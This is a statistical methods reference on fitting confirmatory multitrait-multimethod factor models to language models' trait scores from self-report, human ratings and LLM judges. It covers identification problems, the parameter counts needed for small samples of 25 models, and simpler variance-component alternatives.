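Comparing correlations can show that a trait outweighs a method, but not how much of a given score comes from each. A confirmatory factor model estimates those amounts. The researcher states in advance which unobserved variables, called factors, affect which scores. Software then looks for the parameter values that best reproduce the observed variances and covariances.

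### Splitting a score into trait, method and error

For a score on trait *i* obtained by method *k*, the usual equation is:

- *Y*ᵢₖ = *a*ᵢₖ · *T*ᵢ + *b*ᵢₖ · *M*ₖ + *E*ᵢₖ

*Y*ᵢₖ is the score's distance from its mean. *T*ᵢ is the trait factor, which affects every score for trait *i*, and *M*ₖ is the method factor, which affects every score from method *k*. *E*ᵢₖ is the remainder, which contains random error and anything peculiar to that one combination of trait and method. The numbers *a*ᵢₖ and *b*ᵢₖ, called loadings, give the strength of each effect. If the factors have a variance of 1 and trait factors do not correlate with method factors, the variances add up:

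- Var(*Y*ᵢₖ) = *a*ᵢₖ² + *b*ᵢₖ² + Var(*E*ᵢₖ)

The variance of a standardized score with a trait loading of .60 and a method loading of .70 is therefore 36% trait, 49% method and 15% error. The invented matrices at the start of this reference also divided variance into trait, method and error, but gave every score the same shares. A factor model estimates the shares separately for each score, so it can show that a questionnaire's caution score contains much more method variance than its verbosity score.

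The equation also determines what each correlation in the matrix should be:

- convergent = product of the trait loadings + product of the method loadings × correlation between the method factors
- heterotrait-monomethod = product of the trait loadings × correlation between the trait factors + product of the method loadings
- heterotrait-heteromethod = product of the trait loadings × correlation between the trait factors + product of the method loadings × correlation between the method factors

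### A factor for every trait and every method

The correlated trait-correlated method model follows from this equation. Marsh (1989), in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, gives its usual form, with at least three traits and three methods. Trait factors may correlate with each other, as may method factors, but no trait factor may correlate with a method factor. Without that restriction, the variance components would not sum to the total variance, and software would almost never find a usable solution.

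Widaman proposed in 1985 that researchers also fit simpler versions of the model and compare them. If removing the trait factors makes the fit much worse, the methods converge on something. A much worse fit without the method factors means that the scores contain method variance. Marsh warns that a model with only one general factor is ambiguous, because researchers usually cannot tell from the data whether that factor is a trait or a method. In a panel of language models, it could be general capability, a trained "good assistant" character or a habit of choosing high numbers.

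The full model has a deeper problem with identification. A model is identified if only one set of values can produce a given covariance matrix. Suppose every loading equals 1 and every score has an error variance of .30. These three sets of values then produce the same matrix:

| Trait variance | Covariance between traits | Method variance | Covariance between methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | .20 | .20 | .00 |
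| .40 | .10 | .30 | .10 |
| .30 | .00 | .40 | .20 |

In each row, the convergent correlation is .50, the heterotrait-monomethod correlation is .40 and the heterotrait-heteromethod correlation is .20. Adding a constant to all the trait variances and covariances, and subtracting it from all the method variances and covariances, does not change anything a researcher can observe. Yet the trait accounts for 50% of the variance in the first row and 30% in the last, and the correlation between traits falls from .40 to zero. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the data how much variance the methods share, which is the main worry when all the methods rely on generated text.

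Eid (2000), in *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions*, points out that the model is unidentified whenever all the scores that load on a factor have equal loadings. Unequal loadings can identify it in principle, but in practice the loadings are often similar, and many different solutions then fit almost equally well. The psychologist Kenny, who helped develop these models, notes that the software may fail to converge, return wild estimates with very large standard errors, or give a trait a negative loading, although the fit is almost always excellent. Another common symptom is a negative variance, known as a Heywood case.

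A solution without such symptoms can still mislead, because its method factors may contain trait variance. Marsh found apparent cases of this in three data sets and supported his reading by correlating the method factors with outside criteria. A study of language models could use word counts as the criterion. If the "self-report method" factor predicted how much a model writes, it would probably contain some trait variance in verbosity.

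Marsh and Bailey (1991), in a later paper also called *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, measured how often the model fails. They built 255 matrices from surveys of 1,556 American schoolboys, treating four waves of data collection as the methods, and simulated 180 more. The software found a proper solution for only 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. When both the matrix and the sample were small, the software failed for all of the real matrices and 90% of the simulated ones.

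### Letting the errors correlate instead

The correlated uniqueness model drops the method factors. It treats each score as the sum of a trait component and a remainder, and it allows remainders from the same method to correlate. If the remainders of the questionnaire's caution and verbosity scores correlate, that is evidence of method variance.

This model doesn't require a method to affect all traits through one common factor. For example, a judge can be lenient when rating caution and reward length when rating verbosity. With three traits, the model is equivalent to one with uncorrelated method factors. With more traits it is more flexible, so comparing the two models tests whether a single factor per method is enough.

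It is also far more stable. Marsh and Bailey obtained proper solutions with it for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. In the simulations, where they knew the true values, its estimates were more accurate than the full model's when both gave proper solutions.

However, the correlated uniqueness model assumes that different methods share no method variance. In the example above, fitting it therefore always gives the first row of the table, where the covariance between methods is zero. If the second row is true, the estimated trait share will be 50% instead of 40%, and the estimated correlation between traits will be .40 instead of .25. When a language model's self-report and an LLM judge both reflect the same idea of a good assistant, the correlated uniqueness model counts that idea as part of the trait. Eid adds that the correlated uniqueness model mixes stable method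 effects with random error, so it can underestimate the reliability of the scores.

Another solution is Kenny and Kashy's 1992 fixed method model, which assumes that the method effects on each case add up to zero. If a questionnaire makes a language model look half a point too cautious, the other methods together must make it look half a point too reckless. This assumption identifies the factor model, but Kenny and Kashy thought it might be too restrictive. It also requires all the methods to use the same scale, so a five-point questionnaire can't be compared directly with a number of cards.

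### One method factor fewer than methods

Eid's own model starts by choosing one method as the reference. The trait factor is then simply the true score on that method, meaning the score without random error. For each other method, the model predicts the true score from the reference and calls whatever it cannot predict the method effect:

- reference method: *Y* = *T*ᵢ + *E*
- any other method: *Y* = constant + *a* · *T*ᵢ + *b* · *M* + *E*

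A model with three methods therefore has two method factors. The trait and method factors are uncorrelated by definition, because the error of a prediction does not correlate with the predictor. In the two earlier models, researchers have to assume that these factors are uncorrelated.

The model still assumes linear relations between true scores, uncorrelated random errors, and a single method factor for each non-reference method. The last assumption is the hardest to defend with LLM judges, because it requires a judge's departures from the reference on verbosity to correlate perfectly, across models, with its departures on caution. In Contreras's data, the judges' verbosity ratings followed word counts closely, but their responsiveness ratings hardly did, so a single factor probably doesn't describe their errors.

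The model splits a score's reliable variance into consistency, the part that the reference method predicts, and method specificity, the remainder. Suppose human raters are the reference method, their true scores correlate at .60 with a judge's, and the judge's scores have a reliability of .80. Consistency is then .60² × .80 = .29 of the variance in the judge's scores, method specificity is (1 − .60²) × .80 = .51, and the other .20 is error.

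With at least three traits and three methods, the model is always identified. Two methods are enough if there are at least three traits and they correlate. With two traits and two methods, the researcher has to add restrictions, such as fixing all loadings at 1, which this model allows.

Eid applied the model to data from a 1984 study in which 80 managers were rated on three traits by themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates. Kenny and Kashy had struggled to fit the correlated trait-correlated method model to these data. Eid's model gave a proper solution and fit well with self-ratings as the reference (*p* = .30, where a low value would mean a poor fit), and somewhat worse with supervisor (*p* = .13) or subordinate ratings (*p* = .10). The estimated reliabilities ranged from .28 to .72. Eid suspects that the low ones reflect more than random error, because a single score per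 trait-method combination cannot separate error from stable effects specific to that combination. Two scores per combination, such as averages over two sets of prompts, would help separate the two.

### What "method" means depends on the reference

Contreras's results for responsiveness show how much the choice matters. Self-report correlated at .18 with human ratings and .53 with judge ratings, and the two kinds of rating correlated at .59. For a single trait, the correlation between two method factors is roughly the partial correlation between those methods after removing what the reference predicts:

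| Reference | Method factors | Partial correlation | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | humans and judges | .59 | agreement among observers that self-report misses |
| Human ratings | self-report and judges | .53 | what models and judges share but people do not see |
| Judge ratings | self-report and humans | −.19 | what self-report and people share apart from the judges' view |

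With self-report as the reference, the "method variance" in human ratings consists largely of observed behavior that the model's self-description doesn't capture. Most researchers would want to call that the trait. With human ratings as the reference, the method factors contain whatever self-description and judges add to or leave out of the impression that people form. (These partial correlations do not correct for measurement error, and noise in the human ratings probably inflates the .53.)

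A study of how models behave should therefore use human ratings, or a behavioral task that people have checked, as the reference. A study of what models say about themselves can reasonably use self-report. Eid also shows how to choose a reference when theory gives no guidance. In a survey of 531 people about sunbathing, he split the sample in half and looked for the reference that fit best in both halves. Splitting the sample works with several hundred personas but is hardly practical with 25 models. Even in a large sample, the best-fitting reference might not match the study's claim.

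An untrustworthy reference can also hide errors in the other methods. Sunkavalli simulated a similar design, in which a researcher trusts one outside reference and uses it to estimate how strongly a second one correlates with the judges' shared error. The true correlation was .50, and the estimate matched it when the trusted reference was free of that error. As the trusted reference's own correlation with the error rose to .2, .4 and .6, the estimate fell to .41, .27 and zero. At .6, the researcher would have wrongly concluded that the second reference was free of the error.

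### Counting parameters for 25 models

A study that measures five traits by three methods, with one score for each trait-method combination, has 15 scores per unit. Each model's free parameters are estimated from the 15 variances and 105 covariances of these scores, 120 values in total. The models in the table have factor variances fixed at 1.

| Free parameters | Correlated trait-correlated method | Correlated uniqueness | One method factor fewer |
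|---|---|---|---|
| Trait loadings | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Method loadings | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Correlations between traits | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Correlations between methods | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Error variances | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Covariances between errors | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 58 | 70 | 51 |
| Values left over to test the fit | 62 | 50 | 69 |

In principle, all three have more than enough values. But all 120 values come from the same 25 language models, and each correlation has a standard error of up to about .20. Marsh and Bailey cite a recommendation of at least 100 cases, and preferably 200, based on simpler models in which each score has only one factor. They expect models with trait and method factors to need more cases. The smallest sample they drew from the survey had 125 boys, five times as many cases as Contreras had.

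His published correlations show what can go wrong. If the method factors are uncorrelated, the three convergent correlations for a trait are enough to calculate the trait's share of each score. For self-report, the formula is:

- trait share = *r*(self, human) · *r*(self, judge) / *r*(human, judge)

The other two shares follow by exchanging the labels.

| Trait | Self-report | Human ratings | Judge ratings |
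|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .16 | .20 | 1.74 |
| Deference | −.06 | −.18 | −.35 |
| Guardedness | .02 | .80 | .50 |
| Boldness | −.02 | −.50 | −.61 |
| Verbosity | .15 | 1.06 | .27 |

A share of variance has to lie between 0 and 1, so four of the five traits give impossible results. Guardedness gives possible shares, but self-report would load negatively on the trait. A full factor model would also use the correlations between different traits, which could change these values. Still, fitting one to these 25 language models would probably produce negative variance estimates. Correlated methods or sampling error alone might be the reason, and 25 cases are too few to tell.

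Entering each model's 30 runs as separate rows would not help. If the runs were identical, the 750 rows would have practically the same covariance matrix as the 25 averages, and so practically the same estimates, including any negative variances. But the standard errors would be more than five times too small, and the usual fit statistic, which multiplies the misfit by the number of rows minus one, would be about 31 times too large.

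Real runs differ, and when the methods use separate conversations, this variation adds to the variance of each score but not to the covariances between methods. It can turn a negative error variance into a positive one, which makes the solution look better even though the data contain no new information about how models differ.

### Factor models of language models so far

No published study appears to fit a model with both trait and method factors to language models' trait scores. The available evidence comes from factor models that cover only one method or one trait.

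Contreras fitted confirmatory models to his 100 self-report items, using the second half of the runs. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares a model's misfit with that of a baseline in which no items correlate. A value of 1 means perfect fit, and .95 is the usual standard.

| Model | CFI |
|---|---|
| Each of 100 items loads on one factor | .528 |
| Items may load on several factors | .646 |
| Six best items per factor, one factor each | .813 |

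The strict model thus removes only about 53% of the baseline's excess misfit. It missed the criteria that Contreras had set before collecting data, and he then adopted the version with additional loadings as his main model. He argues that CFI falls as the number of items per factor rises, and he relies instead on how closely the factors replicate between halves of the runs. His argument about CFI is sound but limited, because even the 30-item version has a CFI well below .95. The poor fit suggests that five factors leave many relations between the items unexplained.

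A factor model fitted only to self-report items doesn't measure the balance of trait and method, because any of its factors could be a disposition or a way of answering. One remedy is to add a factor for acquiescence, on which every item loads in the same direction whatever its content. Sühr and colleagues note that the psychologists who wrote the BFI-2, a human personality questionnaire, did this in their own model. This requires scales with items keyed in both directions. Contreras warns that two of his scales, boldness and verbosity, are in effect keyed in only one direction, so acquiescence would be hard to tell apart from those two factors.

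Sunkavalli comes closest to a model with both trait and method factors, but his cases are 499 answers, and his only trait is the quality of an answer. A second factor represents the error that six LLM judges share. The judges' loadings on quality ranged from .32 to .87, too uneven for his own formula, so he also fitted an ordinary factor model that lets the loadings differ. The estimates were poorly determined, and the model did not recover the amounts of shared error that he had built into the data. This is a single data set, but it suggests that several hundred cases may not be enough either.

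Large samples also don't help much if scores from different methods barely correlate. Harry and colleagues had 5,001 posts, but their two methods' scores for the same scale correlated at only .06. If a trait contributed equally to both scores, it would account for 6% of the variance in each. With two methods, estimating the model also depends on correlations between different traits across methods, and those were about as weak.

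### Personas, runs and raters inside models

When each model plays many personas, a multilevel factor model treats the covariance matrix of the scores as a sum:

- total covariance matrix = matrix between models + matrix within models

Each matrix can have its own trait and method factors. With 25 models and 100 personas, the matrix between models still rests on 25 cases, so the researcher should leave it unrestricted and fit factors only to the differences among personas. That means subtracting a model's average on each score from its personas' values. (This does not create the false negative correlations that come from subtracting a persona's average over its traits.)

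The design requires every persona to complete every method. If all 25 language models play the same 100 characters, the effective sample size is closer to 100 than to 2,500, because an unusual character will be unusual in most models. Writing different characters for each language model avoids this but makes the models harder to compare. A two-level factor model usually assumes that the loadings are the same in all language models, which the researcher can check by fitting the factor model separately to a few of them.

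These factor models are most practical in persona studies, because a researcher can write 200 distinct characters far more easily than find 200 models. For Zhang and colleagues' design, with six facets and three methods, the three models would have 72, 96 and 64 parameters, so their 75 documented personas would be too few. A larger sample would separate trait variance from method variance more precisely, but the trait factor would still include any stereotype that all three methods share.

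When runs are the unit of analysis, all the methods have to be used in the same conversation, in an order that varies between runs. Separate conversations would leave no run-level covariance for a trait factor to explain.

Interchangeable raters, such as people drawn at random to read a transcript, form their own level in the model. Eid, Nussbeck and colleagues place this level below the unit being rated, while a self-report stays at the unit's level because each unit has only one. A halo effect can then be detected at the rater level. If raters who score an answer higher on caution than other raters do also score it higher on responsiveness and boldness, the extra covariance comes from the raters rather than the answer.

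This design needs at least two raters per response, each rating all the traits. Contreras's human ratings nearly meet that requirement, since 295 of his 300 responses have two or more ratings on all five traits. Each rater rated six responses, so the factor model would also need a term for a rater's habits across responses. The analysis could measure halo among the raters, but 25 language models are too few to support a full trait-and-method model at that level.

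Studies that measure the same units on several dates could use the model in *A Multimethod Latent State-Trait Model for Structurally Different And Interchangeable Methods*. It combines both kinds of method with latent state-trait theory, which separates lasting differences from those specific to one occasion. For a hosted language model, an occasion might be a month, as long as the provider has not replaced the model in between.

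### What to do when the full model is too large

Using fewer traits reduces the number of free parameters. With three traits and three methods, the three models have 33, 30 and 28 instead of 58, 70 and 51. But Marsh and Bailey found that the correlated trait-correlated method model fails most often in small matrices with small samples. Dropping traits is therefore sensible only with one of the other two models, and the researcher should choose which traits to keep before seeing the correlations.

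Fixing loadings removes more parameters. In Eid's model, a researcher can assume that each non-reference method has the same trait loading for all five traits, that each method factor affects all traits equally, and that error variances differ only between methods. This reduces the number of free parameters from 51 to 23. These assumptions are strong. For instance, the self-reports in Contreras's study agreed with human ratings much better on verbosity than on guardedness, and a common loading would average over that difference. The same restrictions would make the correlated trait-correlated method model unidentified.

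Bayesian estimation combines the data with a prior, a statement of which parameter values are plausible before the data are considered. A prior can rule out negative variances, so the analysis always gives an answer. But the data cannot show which row of the identification table above is correct, and adding cases would not help. The trait share will be near .50 under a prior that the methods are unrelated and near .30 under a prior that they correlate at .50. The researcher should therefore report results under several priors. Marsh similarly argued that restrictions forcing variances to be positive tended to hide the signs of a bad model without fixing it.

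The simplest alternative is to estimate a few variance components from averages of the correlations:

- trait variance = average convergent − average heterotrait-heteromethod
- method variance = average heterotrait-monomethod − average heterotrait-heteromethod
- general variance = average heterotrait-heteromethod

For the matrix in the identification example, these are .30, .20 and .20, with .30 left for error. The general variance of .20 could reflect what the traits have in common, what the methods have in common, or both, and the calculation does not assign it to either trait or method factors. *A Multilevel Multitrait-Multimethod Analysis* explains that multilevel models of this kind are equivalent to factor models with extra restrictions. The multilevel models have no advantage for a matrix alone, but they can include further information about the traits or the units, such as a language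 model's developer.

With 25 models, variance components seem to be the most that the data can support, and even these estimates need intervals from resampling whole models. Variance components assume that the variance is split the same way for every trait, so the researcher should also report the separate correlations. If the general variance is large, adding a third method that doesn't depend on generated text will do more to explain it than fitting a more elaborate factor model.
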